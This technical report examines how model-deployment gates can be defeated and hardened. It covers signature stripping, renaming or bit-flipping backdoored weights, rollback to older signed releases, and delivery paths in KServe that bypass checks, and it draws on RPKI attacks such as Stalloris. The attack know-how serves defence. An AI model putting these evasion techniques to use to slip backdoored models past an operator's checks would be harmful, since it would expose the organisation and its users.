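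Researchers in access control have studied the same weakness under the name "attribute hiding". Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, give the example of an organisation in which people may not review documents submitted by someone of their own nationality. For a document from an Austrian member, one possible policy denies access to Austrians and allows everyone else. A reviewer who is both French and Austrian can't open the document unless she hides her Austrian nationality. Griesmayer and Morisset call a policy "resistant" if adding information to an allowed request never causes a denial, so this policy is not resistant.

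A policy that allows French reviewers and denies everyone else is resistant, because reviewers can't gain access by hiding a nationality. However, a resistant policy can still be wrong, and this one admits the reviewer who is both French and Austrian, whom the organisation wanted to keep out. To exclude Austrians reliably, the organisation needs to learn nationalities from a source that the reviewers can't edit.

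Requiring some information to be present also doesn't help much. Griesmayer and Morisset's policy language distinguishes a missing attribute from a wrong one, so a request with no nationality gives an inconclusive result. But if the reviewer hides one of her two nationalities, her request still looks complete. Similarly, a gate that requires "a scan report" can't detect that someone has hidden the worse of two reports.

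Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool, ATRAP, that searches for a request showing that a policy is not resistant, or tries to prove that it is. It sometimes fails to do either. For a model gate, a simpler test may be enough. The operator can run the gate on every subset of one model's attestations and check whether removing an attestation ever turns a refusal into an admission. Five attestations have only 32 subsets. The operator should include a failed signature among the attestations, because the bank's original policy fails the test in that case.

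### Revocation needs its own channel

Operators sometimes need evidence to count against a model. If someone discovers a backdoor in a signed release of Granite, a revocation notice has to make the gate refuse a model it would otherwise admit. A monotonic policy doesn't let an attestation do that. And if the notice travels with the model, an attacker can delete it as easily as he deleted the signature.

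The solution is to treat revocations as part of the operator's policy. The decision is then d(S, R), where S is the evidence that comes with the model and R is the operator's own list of revocations. The gate should be monotonic in S for any fixed R. An attacker may be able to remove evidence from S, so the operator must make sure the attacker can't remove revocations from R or block the gate from receiving updates to it.

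*Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) describes some of the mechanisms this requires. In its system, DiVerify, a verifier must confirm that a policy is authentic, fresh and not superseded. Verifiers accept only higher version numbers, so an attacker can't restore an old policy by resending it. But version numbers alone don't protect against an attacker who blocks every update, because the gate keeps using the last version it received. The list therefore also needs an expiry date, after which the gate returns "undetermined" for models it can't check against a current list.

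Another method is to withdraw the original approval. GitHub (2025) lets users delete attestations, for example those linked to malicious artifacts. If a gate requires an attestation and always fetches it from GitHub, deleting it causes a refusal, and the policy stays monotonic. But the signature remains valid after deletion, and GitHub recommends downloading a copy first. Anyone with a copy could place it beside the model, and a gate that accepts bundles from the model's directory would verify it. OMS signatures usually sit in that directory, so a publisher can't revoke one just by deleting it from the hub.

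An operator can also require a recent statement of approval, such as "the bank approved this digest as of this week". An attacker who blocks this statement makes the gate refuse the file, which gains him only a delay. However, an outage of the service that issues the statements has the same effect as revoking every approval.

### Why routers accept routes that nobody has authorised

Internet routers treat routes with no authorisation better than routes that fail the check, which may seem odd if the argument so far is right. Bush (2014), in *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (RFC 7115), says that operators should keep using NotFound routes "for a long time", at a lower preference than Valid ones, but should normally not use Invalid routes. This breaks the monotonic principle, because removing the only authorisation that covers an Invalid route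 makes the route NotFound and therefore usable.

Bush's reason is that coverage will be incomplete for a long time, so refusing NotFound routes would cut off much of the internet. A decade later, Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner (2024) reported in *RPKI* that authorisations covered just over half of announced prefixes and that about a quarter of networks enforced the checks. A network that refused NotFound routes would still have lost nearly half of those prefixes.

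Signing covers far fewer models, but this doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for leniency, because refusal is less disruptive for a bank than for a network that has to reach whatever destinations its users want. A bank needs only the models it has decided to use. If its gate blocks one, a project has to wait for someone to assess it or choose a different model.

Routing also has two protections that model gates lack. A hijacker can't delete the victim's authorisation from the repository that holds it. He also has to announce the victim's addresses to receive their traffic, and the authorisation covers those addresses whatever else he changes. By contrast, an attacker who wants a bank to run a backdoored model can give it any name, not just Granite, as long as an employee is willing to download it.

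Refusing NotFound routes would also do little against a deliberate hijacker, who can forge the authorised network's number instead. But an attacker can't forge IBM's signature on a model file, so he has good reason to remove it if the gate accepts unsigned files.

One of Bush's warnings does apply to model gates. Some operators might want to keep Invalid routes at a low preference as a compromise, but those routes may still carry traffic. Suppose network 64500 holds the authorisation for 10.20.0.0/16 and network 64501 announces the smaller block 10.20.7.0/24. Routers send packets to the most specific block that contains the destination, and they use preference only to choose between routes to the same block. Traffic for the smaller block therefore goes to 64501, however low that route's preference. A gate that admits a model with a warning makes a similar compromise, since the warning does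 not stop the model from running.

### Email and Linux

Email handles this more consistently. In DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain signs a message and publishes its public key in the Domain Name System. Under RFC 6376, the DKIM standard, receivers should treat a message whose signatures all fail the same as one with no signature, because signatures often break harmlessly in transit, for example when a mailing list adds a footer. This rule is monotonic, because deleting a failed signature doesn't improve a message's chances of being accepted.

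DKIM thus avoids the removal problem by being equally lenient in both cases. A domain owner who wants to be strict in both can use a companion standard, DMARC. The owner publishes a DNS record to ask receivers to reject mail that claims to come from the domain but passes neither DKIM nor a separate check on the sending server. A forger can leave out the DKIM signature but can't delete the record, because he doesn't control the domain's DNS.

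DKIM is lenient about failed signatures because mailing lists add text to legitimate messages, but that reason doesn't apply to most models. No intermediary legitimately changes Granite on its way to the bank, and if a download is damaged, the bank can download it again. Quantization legitimately changes the bytes, but it produces a new artifact that needs its own attestation.

Linux comes closer to the bank's original policy. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can load extra code from files called modules, and a module's signature is at the end of its file. According to the kernel's documentation on module signing, in permissive mode the kernel loads unsigned modules and marks itself as "tainted", while in restrictive mode it loads only modules whose signatures it can verify. In either mode, the kernel rejects a module whose signature block it cannot parse. In permissive mode,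 the same module will load if someone removes the damaged block from the end of the file.

This is tolerable because loading a module normally requires administrator rights, and someone with those rights on a permissive machine already has many other ways to interfere with the machine. People also have ordinary reasons to load unsigned modules, such as using a driver they compiled themselves. The taint mark helps whoever investigates a crash but doesn't restrict what the module can do. A model gate has to protect against people who don't already control the bank's servers, so it needs something closer to the restrictive setting.

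### Turning Invalid into NotFound

A hijacker who can't delete an authorisation may still be able to stop routers from receiving it. Routers rely on a separate program, called a relying party, to download and validate authorisations. *Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) showed how an attacker could interrupt those downloads until a protected block became NotFound.

The attack exploits limits on how many requests a repository will answer from one address. The attacker sends a burst of requests that appear to come from the relying party, and the repository then temporarily ignores that address, including the relying party's genuine request. The relying party keeps using its stored copy of the data, so the attacker has to repeat this until the copy expires. Of 28,330 manifests (signed lists of a repository's contents) that Hlavacek and colleagues downloaded in July 2021, 53%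 were valid for at most 24 hours. Routinator, the most widely used relying party, refreshes its data every 10 minutes, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack 144 times to block updates for a full day.

The attacker can also reduce the traffic he needs by setting up a long chain of his own repositories, each of which refers the relying party to the next and answers as slowly as possible. In tests, this delayed Routinator by up to 2.6 hours per refresh. In a middle case with an even chance of success, it cut the attacker's traffic from 74,820 packets a second to 4,800. Once the stored data expires, routers treat the victim's addresses as though nobody had ever protected them, and the attacker can announce them himself.

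Hlavacek and colleagues found that at least 47% of public repositories were vulnerable to the rate-limiting attack. Those repositories covered about 60% of RPKI-protected IPv4 addresses. The researchers attacked only their own network and repository, so the figures measure exposure, not actual hijacks.

Hlavacek and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, treating a route as Invalid when the relying party can't retrieve its authorisations, would let ordinary network failures cut off legitimate destinations. Losing access to one of the five regional registries could affect the whole internet, because any of them can issue authorisations for any address block. Attackers could also cause such failures. The researchers mainly recommend hosting repositories on more reliable servers instead, though they acknowledge that this leaves the underlying trade-off in place.

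A model gate can do better than RPKI, which gives the same state to an address block that nobody has authorised and one whose authorisation failed to arrive. A gate can return "unattested" for the first case and "undetermined" for the second. If it refuses new deployments in both cases, an attacker who cuts off the trust service delays the bank's next deployment but doesn't get his own model admitted. But if the gate admits undetermined models, cutting off the service works as well as deleting the signature.

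Protection can also disappear without an attack. Schulmann and colleagues describe how Amazon's certificates included an optional name field that the RPKI standard doesn't mention. Three of the four major relying parties ignored the field, but the fourth, Fort, rejected the certificates. This left more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes open to hijacking in networks that used Fort. The relying-party software may also fail. *Batch Me If You Can* (2026) reports 21 previously unknown flaws in this software, all of which let an attacker manipulate or disable validation. The attacker only had to place a malicious file in his own repository and wait for relying parties to download it. Developers have fixed all the flaws except those in OctoRPKI, which is no longer maintained. Software that checks model signatures also has to read untrusted files, so a gate should treat a crash in that software as "undetermined"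 and never as "unattested".

### Telling "never signed" from "signature removed"

An operator who wants to admit some unsigned models without being vulnerable to the removal attack needs to know which models should have signatures. The operator can't tell from the files, because a model stripped of its signature looks the same as one that was never signed, so the information has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control.

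DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the DNS, gets this information from the level above. When the owner of example.com starts signing, the operator of .com publishes a signed record containing a digest of the owner's key. A program looking up example.com asks .com for that record:

- If the record exists, the program expects signed answers from example.com. It rejects an answer with a missing signature just as it rejects one with a broken signature.
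- If the record doesn't exist, .com returns a signed list of the types of record that it does hold for example.com. The key record is not on the list, which proves that example.com hasn't set up signing, so the program accepts unsigned answers.
- If neither the record nor the proof arrives, the program has no basis for accepting an unsigned answer and rejects it.

RFC 4033, which set out the current design in 2005, calls names in the second group "insecure" and answers that should have a valid signature but don't "bogus". The design is monotonic because the proof of absence is itself signed, so an attacker who removes it causes a rejection.

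A model hub already has a list of its publishers, so it could sign a statement that a given account has never registered a signing key. No major hub appears to offer this. The statement would show only that nobody had removed a signature, and the unsigned model could still be unsafe to run.

Until hubs provide something similar, operators can keep their own lists of publishers known to sign. For NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, the bank can record March 2025 as the start of signing and refuse any later model that is unsigned, since older models may legitimately lack a signature. The entry for Granite works the same way, and the bank should refuse an unsigned copy just as it would one whose signature fails. These lists need some upkeep, because if IBM ended its experimental signing, the gate would refuse genuine models until someone changed the entry.

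### Refusing weaker evidence than before

A gate can set some of these expectations automatically by comparing each release with earlier ones. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes how pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, does this. When the trustPolicy setting is "no-downgrade", pnpm refuses to install a version with weaker evidence than earlier releases had. For example, if earlier versions came from a "trusted publisher" (an automated build service that the package registry has confirmed) and the new one has only provenance or no evidence, pnpm refuses it. A package that has never had any evidence still installs, because its trust level hasn't fallen.

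Such a refusal can be a false alarm. *Trust policy downgrades*, the guide to the same setting in another tool, aube, says that a refusal may indicate a stolen token or a malicious co-maintainer. But it may also mean that a maintainer published an urgent fix by hand, or that a project automates one major version and not another. The guide recommends treating the failure as a reason to investigate.

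pnpm has since added two ways to relax the rule. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.22*, introduced a list of packages or exact versions that users can exempt. From version 10.27, according to Rush Stack's *PnpmOptionsConfiguration.trustPolicyIgnoreAfterMinutes property*, users can also have pnpm ignore downgrades in releases older than a chosen age. The likely reasoning is that someone would have noticed a malicious release by then. That is more plausible for a popular JavaScript package than for a model, since a backdoor in a model's weights may show no sign until the right input triggers it. An exemption for one exact version is safer, and a model gate can make it safer still by tying it to a digest.

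The comparison also requires a history that the attacker can't rewrite. If he has taken over a publisher's account on a hub, he may be able to delete the earlier signatures along with the latest one, leaving no downgrade to detect. The bank should therefore keep its own record of the strongest evidence it has seen from each publisher. It also has to decide which releases to compare. Granite 3.2 2B and its successor have different names, so a history kept for each name would start again with every release, while a history for the whole IBM account would carry over.

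Even an account-wide history can't help with a model that shows no connection to IBM. Suppose the attacker renames his altered Granite "ledger-summariser-2b" and uploads it, unsigned, from a new account. No entry requires a signature for that name, and the account has no earlier releases to compare. The gate correctly returns "unattested" and "unregistered", as it would for an honest newcomer's first model. If the bank admits models with those results, the attacker can avoid every rule about Granite by changing the model's name.

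## Default-deny rules and allow-lists

Renaming the altered Granite to "ledger-summariser-2b" helps the attacker only if the bank's gate admits models that no rule mentions. Under a default-deny rule, the gate refuses everything that the operator has not permitted in an allow-list, which can name digests, signers or sources. It would refuse "ledger-summariser-2b" without having to recognise it as Granite or find anything wrong with it.

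### Why permission is the safer starting point

In 1965 Edward Glaser suggested that computer systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle now known as "fail-safe defaults". The designer specifies the conditions for granting access, and the system refuses access in every other case. In a large system, the designer will overlook some things that need protecting, and this principle makes them inaccessible by default.

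Mistakes are also easier to notice in an allow-list than in a deny-list (a list of models to refuse). If an administrator at the bank mistypes a digest in the allow-list, the gate refuses a model that the bank's engineers need, and they will probably complain the same day. With the same mistake in a deny-list, the gate admits a model that the bank wanted to block, and everything appears to work.

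A deny-list can contain only models that somebody has already examined and found to be bad. If it identifies them by digest, it doesn't cover close copies. Granite 3.2 2B has roughly two billion weights, and flipping the last bit of one of them changes the digest but has practically no effect on the model's answers. An attacker who picks 100 weights and decides for each whether to flip its last bit can produce 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) versions of a backdoored model, each with a different digest. Listing bad models by name works no better, since an attacker can easily rename a model. A scanner that looks for suspicious contents may catch some of these copies, but only if someone has recognised the pattern before.

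The main objection to default-deny is that most of the models it refuses are harmless. If one in 10,000 unlisted models were malicious, the gate would refuse 9,999 good models for every bad one. But refusing a good model only delays the bank's work and takes some staff time, while a backdoored model that gets through may go unnoticed until someone has used the backdoor. The objection is strongest where people try many models and each could do little damage, as on a research machine with no access to customer data.

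### What official guidance asks for

Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, set out the advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on allow-lists for ordinary software. ("Whitelist" is an older word for allow-list.) They also define a "graylist" of items that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious. An unattested model that the bank has never assessed belongs there. The guide describes three ways for a system to treat such items:

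- block everything that is not on the whitelist;
- ask the user or an administrator to decide each time;
- block only what is on the blacklist, and let the rest run.

A gate is default-deny only if it blocks every file that is not on the allow-list. With models, asking the user whether to admit an unlisted file is a poor substitute, because the engineer who wants the model would be making the decision, usually with no more evidence than the gate has.

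Sedgewick and colleagues find allow-lists more practical on centrally managed machines with a steady set of programs, and strongly recommend them where the risk is high. Elsewhere, they advise an organisation to assess first whether the security is worth the disruption, and warn that it will need dedicated staff to maintain the list. A bank's production servers are well suited to an allow-list, since the same few models may run there for months.

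NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has separate controls for default-allow and default-deny rules. Under CM-7(4), an organisation lists the programs that may not run and allows all others. Under CM-7(5), it lists the programs that may run, refuses all others, and reviews the list at a frequency it chooses. Under CM-14, it prevents the installation of designated components unless it has verified that they are signed with a certificate it approves.

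NIST also groups controls into baselines, starting sets for systems of low, moderate or high impact. CM-7(5) is in the moderate and high baselines, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*, while UpGuard's *CM-14* lists the signature control in none. An organisation that follows the moderate baseline therefore needs an allow-list for its software, but the software on the list can be unsigned. The bank's entry for tiny-random-gpt2 likewise approves an unsigned model by its digests.

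It is less clear whether these controls apply to model weights. CM-7(5) covers programs that execute. The loading code that comes with a model is plainly a program, but weights are data that another program reads. NIST (2026) began to address such questions in a draft outline that adapts SP 800-53 to predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The outline would include models in an organisation's baseline configuration, the agreed record of what a system contains. It also proposes controls on integrity, provenance and component authenticity. It names neither CM-7(5) nor CM-14, although it describes its list of controls as incomplete and assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline. An operator could reasonably infer that approved models belong on an allow-list, but NIST has not said so explicitly.

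NIST planned to release a full draft for public comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only a concept paper and the outline. (The project's name changed after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) For now, an operator has to apply the general software controls to models by analogy.

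### What an allow-list can name

An allow-list entry can identify a model by its bytes, its signer, a signed name and version, or its source.

| The entry names | What the gate admits | Upkeep | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digests | Those bytes only, signed or unsigned | An edit for every release | An outdated list blocks new releases and keeps admitting old ones |
| A signer | Everything the signer has signed or ever will | An edit when a signer joins, leaves or changes identity | It admits the signer's old and unsuitable models |
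| A signer, model name and version | One release, or a range of releases, from that signer | An edit for each new version or range | It depends on a trustworthy record of which files belong to which version |
| A source location | Whatever the location holds at the time | Almost none | Anyone who can write to the location can get a model admitted |

Digests are the only option here that lets the bank admit a particular unattested model without trusting its source. The allow-list entry must cover every file the server will load, not just the weights, and the gate should refuse a directory that contains a loadable file the entry doesn't list.

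Sedgewick and colleagues note that a digest helps only if somebody already knows that it belongs to a good file. The list also needs upkeep, because a patched program has a new digest and the gate will block it until someone updates the list. This is probably more manageable for production models than for office software. A bank that runs 12 models and updates each four times a year would make 48 additions and 48 removals a year.

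A signer entry needs much less attention, and it lets a new Granite release through on the day IBM signs it, even if nobody at the bank has seen that release. Using one means trusting all of a publisher's products, which Sedgewick and colleagues call a possibly faulty assumption, since an organisation may want only some of them. It also concentrates risk, because anyone who takes over the signing account can get any model past the gate. A signer-only list also blocks every unsigned model, including those the bank has examined and wants to use.

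The way an operator writes a signer entry can widen it further. Sigstore's software for checking container images, described below, accepts patterns as well as exact addresses, so a loose pattern may match signers the operator never considered. The software can also require an attestation of a given type. Unless the operator adds a test of the contents, it checks only that a trusted signer made an attestation of that type. A scan report that lists serious flaws would then satisfy the entry, just as a clean report would.

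Location entries resemble file paths, which Sedgewick and colleagues call very weak on their own because any malicious file in the folder can run. They consider a path stronger if only authorised administrators can add or change files there. An entry for a public hub account is therefore as weak as the account's password. An entry for the bank's internal store may be reasonable if models can enter the store only through an import service that checks each one. The import service then in effect becomes the gate, as it would under a similar arrangement in the guide, the "trusted updater", whose files go onto the allow-list automatically.

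For ordinary software, Sedgewick and colleagues say that combining signatures and digests is generally the most accurate and comprehensive choice, though a burdensome one. They suggest using the signature to confirm that a patch is legitimate, then adding the patch's digest to the allow-list. The bank could register each Granite release this way, using IBM's signature to confirm where the files came from and deciding separately whether to approve them.

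### Genuine signatures on the wrong model

The bank's Granite entry, as described so far, requires IBM's signature on any model named Granite. It does not specify a release, which leaves it open to the following attack:

1. The bank copies Granite 3.2 2B, with its signature, into the storage from which its servers load models.
2. An attacker who can write to that storage replaces the files with those of an older Granite release, including that release's own signature file.
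3. The gate computes the digests, finds that they match the manifest, and confirms that IBM signed it.
4. The gate returns "valid", and the server loads the old release under the new one's name.

Requiring signatures on all models would not stop an attacker who replaces a model with an older release that the publisher signed. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent for software packages as a rollback attack, in which an attacker brings back a version with known security flaws. Users are unlikely to notice, because the package largely works as before. With a language model, the known flaw might be that a certain prompt makes the old release ignore its instructions. A current model that the same publisher signed for a different purpose would also pass the signature check, even if it had no training to refuse harmful requests.

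In *Speranza*, the package repository keeps an authorisation record that lists who may sign each package, much as the bank's entry ties the name Granite to IBM. Such a record blocks other signers, but it would not prevent someone from swapping one Granite release for another, because IBM is allowed to sign both.

The entry must therefore identify the release too, and the gate needs evidence of which release it has received. One source is an attestation in which the publisher signs the model's name and version together with its digests. The gate can then compare the signed name and version with those in the deployment request. An OMS manifest may not be enough, because a list of paths and digests doesn't identify the release they belong to. The directory name and the README can't serve as evidence, because the attacker can edit them.

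If the publisher's signature doesn't cover the version, the bank can keep its own record. When the bank registers a release, it verifies IBM's signature and stores the digests under the name "Granite 3.2 2B". At deployment, the gate compares the files with the digests stored under that name. A single pool of approved digests would not prevent the swap, because the pool might also contain the old release's digests.

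The bank also has to retire old releases. If the allow-list still has an entry for an older Granite, someone can request that model by name without disguising it. The bank can delete the entry or set a minimum version. Version 3.3 clearly follows 3.2, but a 2-billion-weight model and an 8-billion-weight model from the same release have no such order, so the bank should set a separate minimum for each line of models. It will sometimes need to return to an older release because a new one performs badly, and somebody with authority should then lower the minimum deliberately.

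An attacker who can edit the record can undo all of this. Merrill and colleagues describe The Update Framework (TUF), which limits the damage by dividing responsibilities among roles with separate keys. A package repository can keep the keys for the most important roles offline, where an intruder can't reach them. But a TUF repository can still show different users different records, and an intruder who controls it may be able to roll it back to hide his changes. Merrill and colleagues recommend a public, tamper-proof log of every change, which outsiders can audit. A bank with a private registry could send a copy of each change to a system that the registry's administrators can't alter.

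### Which rule prevails

A model can match an entry on the allow-list and another on the deny-list, or match nothing at all. The policy has to settle both cases. In the following version, the deny-list comes first and the default clause last:

```
decide(files, name, use):
    if the digest of any file is on the deny-list:
        return REFUSE ("approval withdrawn")
    for each allow-list entry that covers this name and use:
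        if the files satisfy the entry:
            return ADMIT
    return REFUSE ("no entry permits this model")

if any step cannot finish:
    return REFUSE ("undetermined")
```

Suppose the bank's allow-list has two entries. Entry A permits tiny-random-gpt2 for testing servers if every file has an approved digest. Entry B permits Granite models for summarising internal documents if IBM has signed the files together with the requested name and a version of 3.2 or later. If IBM's signature doesn't cover a version number, the bank would have to list digests for Entry B too. Suppose also the bank has found a fault in Granite 3.2 8B and put the digests of its weights on the deny-list.

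The table shows the decisions for four models, each requested for the use its entry permits. The last two columns show what the decisions would be if the gate checked the allow-list first, or if the default clause admitted models instead of refusing them.

| Model | On the deny-list? | Entry satisfied | Decision | If the allow-list came first | If the default were to admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
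| Granite 3.2 2B, signed | No | B | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| tiny-random-gpt2, unsigned | No | A | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Granite 3.2 8B, signed | Yes | B | Refuse | **Admit** | Refuse |
| ledger-summariser-2b, unsigned | No | None | Refuse | Refuse | **Admit** |

If the allow-list came first, the bank couldn't block a faulty release without rewriting the entry that permits it. A default of "admit" would do more damage, because the allow-list would have no effect and only the deny-list would keep anything out. A Granite model without IBM's signature would fail entry B, but the default clause would then admit it.

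The policy refuses a model if any of its files is on the deny-list, but an allow-list entry like A admits a model only if every file matches. Related models often share a tokenizer, so the bank should choose carefully which files to put on the deny-list. If it listed the tokenizer's digest along with that of the faulty weights, it might also block several sound models.

The pseudocode also has a weakness in that it treats the entries as alternatives, so the most lenient entry that covers a model decides the outcome. Suppose a colleague adds entry C, which permits any model from the bank's internal store. An attacker who can write to the store could then alter Granite 3.2 2B and delete its signature. The files would fail entry B but satisfy entry C, so the gate would admit them.

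To prevent this, the gate can require a model to satisfy every entry that covers it. Let C(m) be the set of entries that cover model m. The two rules are then:

- any entry is enough: admit m if some e in C(m) is satisfied;
- every entry must agree: admit m if C(m) is not empty and all e in C(m) are satisfied.

The condition that C(m) is not empty is easy to forget. In logic and in most programming languages, a statement about all the members of an empty set is true, so a gate that checks only "all covering entries are satisfied" will admit every model that no entry covers. The rule that requires just one satisfied entry doesn't have this problem, because it rejects models that no entry covers.

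A drawback of requiring every entry to agree is that a new entry can block a model that used to pass. If someone at the bank added an entry that required a signature on every model, the gate would start refusing tiny-random-gpt2. The engineers would notice that quickly, but they might never notice that entry C had let an altered Granite in.

### How existing gates treat an image that no rule covers

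Some of the most developed gates check container images, the software packages that Kubernetes runs. An admission controller examines each request to run something in a Kubernetes cluster and can refuse it. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* documents one such tool, the policy-controller. Each of its policies uses a pattern to select images by name and lists "authorities", such as a public key or a signer's identity. An image must satisfy every policy whose pattern it matches, but it needs to satisfy only one authority in each policy.

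If an image matches no policy, the controller applies its no-match-policy setting, which the operator can set to deny, warn or allow. The default is deny. The "warn" value admits the image with a warning, so it is useful mainly while an operator is introducing the controller.

Chainguard's *How to Install Sigstore Policy Controller*, a guide from a company that distributes container images, demonstrates a default-deny rule. The reader installs the controller, turns it on for one part of a cluster, and tries to run Chainguard's image of the nginx web server. The controller rejects the image with the message "no matching policies". The reader then adds a policy for everything under Chainguard's registry address, and the same image runs.

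In this report's terms, the image was unregistered, and adding an entry solved the problem. The guide's entry names only a source location. It uses what Sigstore calls a static authority, which passes or fails every image that matches the location pattern without checking signatures or attestations. Any image at that location will therefore run, whoever put it there. That keeps the tutorial short, but a production gate would need a key or a signer's identity in the entry.

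Static authorities exist because some images, such as those for helper programs that run beside the main one, have no signatures. Sigstore suggests that operators who want to admit all unsigned images can write a catch-all policy that passes everything, then add stricter policies for particular images. The stricter policies still apply, since an image must satisfy every policy it matches. But because every image matches the catch-all, the controller never uses the no-match setting. If that setting is "deny", an auditor who checked only it would miss that the cluster admits almost any image.

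Kyverno, another policy engine for Kubernetes, can perform similar checks. Sharma gives an example in *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno*, a post on the blog of Nirmata, which sells tools for managing Kyverno. The policy applies to images whose addresses begin with ghcr.io/nirmata/ and refuses any without signed provenance from one build workflow on the main branch of one GitHub repository. It also refuses an image if the check itself fails.

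This policy is strict about Nirmata's images, but its pattern doesn't select images from other registries, so an operator who wants to refuse those as well has to write another rule. Its final test also has the form described above. It requires every image in a list to have at least one verified attestation, so an empty list would pass. The policy is also open to rollback because it names the repository, workflow and branch but no version, so an old image from the same workflow would satisfy it.

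By default, the policy-controller refuses an image that matches no policy, whereas Sharma's policy sets a requirement only for selected images. An operator can find out which kind of gate a cluster has by trying to run a harmless image from an address that no rule covers.

### Default-deny rules and default-deny coverage

A gate that refuses everything unlisted still protects only the places where it runs. By default, the policy-controller runs its checks only in namespaces that an administrator has opted in by attaching a label. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster, often one per team or application. The no-match setting has no effect in namespaces without the label.

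Suppose the bank has 20 namespaces and has labelled 12. Its policy refuses every image that no entry covers, so a reviewer who reads it will see a default-deny rule. But an engineer whose image the controller refuses can still run it in any of the eight unlabelled namespaces he can access. Labelling 60% of the namespaces gives the bank less than 60% of the protection, because anyone trying to avoid the gate will choose a namespace where it doesn't run. Coverage also shrinks as the bank adds namespaces, since each one starts without the label.

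Sigstore explains how to reverse this, so that the controller checks every namespace except those with an "exclude" label. New namespaces are then covered automatically, and an administrator can list the exemptions by searching for the label. Sigstore warns that the change can cause trouble in the namespaces that Kubernetes uses for its own components, and suggests setting the no-match policy to "warn" during the transition. The bank also needs to control who may attach an "exclude" label, because anyone who can add one to a namespace can turn the gate off there.

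Complete mediation is a separate security principle that requires a system to check every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults deny access when a check finds no permission, and complete mediation ensures that the check takes place. A bank needs both, but written policies are better evidence that it denies by default than that it checks every access. For example, CM-14 applies only to the components that an organisation designates, so a bank could designate its device drivers, leave out its models, and still satisfy the control while admitting unsigned models.

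An operator can find the gaps by comparing the models that are running with those the gate has admitted. Under NIST control CM-8(3), an organisation uses automated tools to detect unauthorised components, then cuts off their network access, isolates them or notifies someone. To apply this, the bank would list the digests of the models in use on every server and look for any without a matching approval in the gate's log. Those models would need an explanation.

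Labelling every namespace would still leave models unchecked if they arrive separately from the images. Many servers start from an approved container image and then download the weights from storage or a public hub. The policy-controller checks the image before the container starts, so it cannot check files that the container fetches later.

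## Where the check must run to cover the bytes that are served

KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, usually downloads the model separately from the container image. Models are large, often come from a different team than the software that runs them, and change on a different schedule.

### One deployment, from request to first prediction

Suppose the bank keeps Granite 3.2 2B in a storage bucket and serves it with KServe. Its policy-controller admits only container images from approved signers. A deployment then goes as follows:

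1. An engineer submits a short description of the service. Its storageUri field gives the model's address, s3://bank-models/granite-3.2-2b.
2. KServe turns the description into a pod, a group of containers that run on one machine and can share files. One container holds the model server. KServe adds a second, the storage initializer, and gives it the address.
3. The policy-controller checks the signatures on both container images and admits the pod. The model's address is just a piece of text among the initializer's settings, so the policy-controller ignores it.
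4. Kubernetes chooses a machine, which fetches the two images.
5. The storage initializer downloads whatever it finds at the address into a shared folder, then exits. KServe's documentation describes it as an init container, a kind that must finish before the main containers start.
6. The model server starts, loads the weights from the folder and answers its first request.

The only check happens at step 3, before the model arrives at step 5. If an attacker altered the weights in the bucket last month, the bank will serve the altered weights even though every signature it checked was valid.

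In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Georgii Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, grants that an admission controller could do more than look at images. It could also look up the model's address, consult a signature service, or write an expected digest into the request. But the address may lead to different files by the time the initializer uses it, so something still has to check the files as they arrive. Downloading the model during admission wouldn't solve this, because the initializer would then download it again.

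The files at the same address can also be downloaded many times. KServe starts extra copies of a service when traffic rises, and on this route each copy downloads the model again. If somebody replaces the files in the bucket on Wednesday, a copy that started on Tuesday and one that starts on Thursday will serve different weights under the same name.

Addresses on public hubs have this weakness too. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) gives an example deployment with the model address hf://meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which names no revision. The same release pinned the project's own build tools to exact hashes to prevent supply-chain attacks. An add-on from Kubeflow, the project from which KServe grew, adds another lookup. According to *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer*, it takes a registered model name and version, looks up the model's location in a registry, and downloads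 the model from there. Anyone who can edit the registry can therefore change which files the service loads without changing the request that the gate approved.

### Which delivery routes an admission check can cover

Kliukovkin compares four ways of getting a model to a KServe server. Three of them package the model as an OCI image, the standard container image format, and store it in an image registry.

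| Route | What fetches the model | Can an admission check cover the delivered bytes? | Does the machine keep a copy for later starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar (oci://) | Kubernetes' image-fetching software | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume (oci+native://) | Kubernetes' image-fetching software | Yes | Yes |
| Image download by KServe (oci+fetch://) | The storage initializer | No | No |
| Object storage or model hub (s3://, gs://, hf://) | The storage initializer | No | No |

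A modelcar is an extra container that holds the model and shares its files with the model server. KServe's *Announcing* (2024) explains that modelcars became stable in KServe 0.14, after developers made the machine fetch the model before the main containers start. An image volume attaches the model image to the server as a read-only folder, without the extra container. Kubernetes has supported image volumes by default since version 1.35.

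On both of these routes, the pod's description lists the model as an image. An admission controller can verify the image's signature before the machine fetches it by the same reference. This works only if the reference includes a digest. If the reference uses only a tag, such as "latest", anyone who can write to the registry can point the tag at another image after the check.

The bank might sign a model image, keep it in its own registry, and serve it as an image volume. If it then moved the service to an older cluster without image volumes, it might switch to the third route, oci+fetch://. The storage initializer would then fetch the image, and the admission controller would no longer verify it, even though neither the model nor the policy had changed. This route was still under review in July 2026, so the bank may not face that choice yet.

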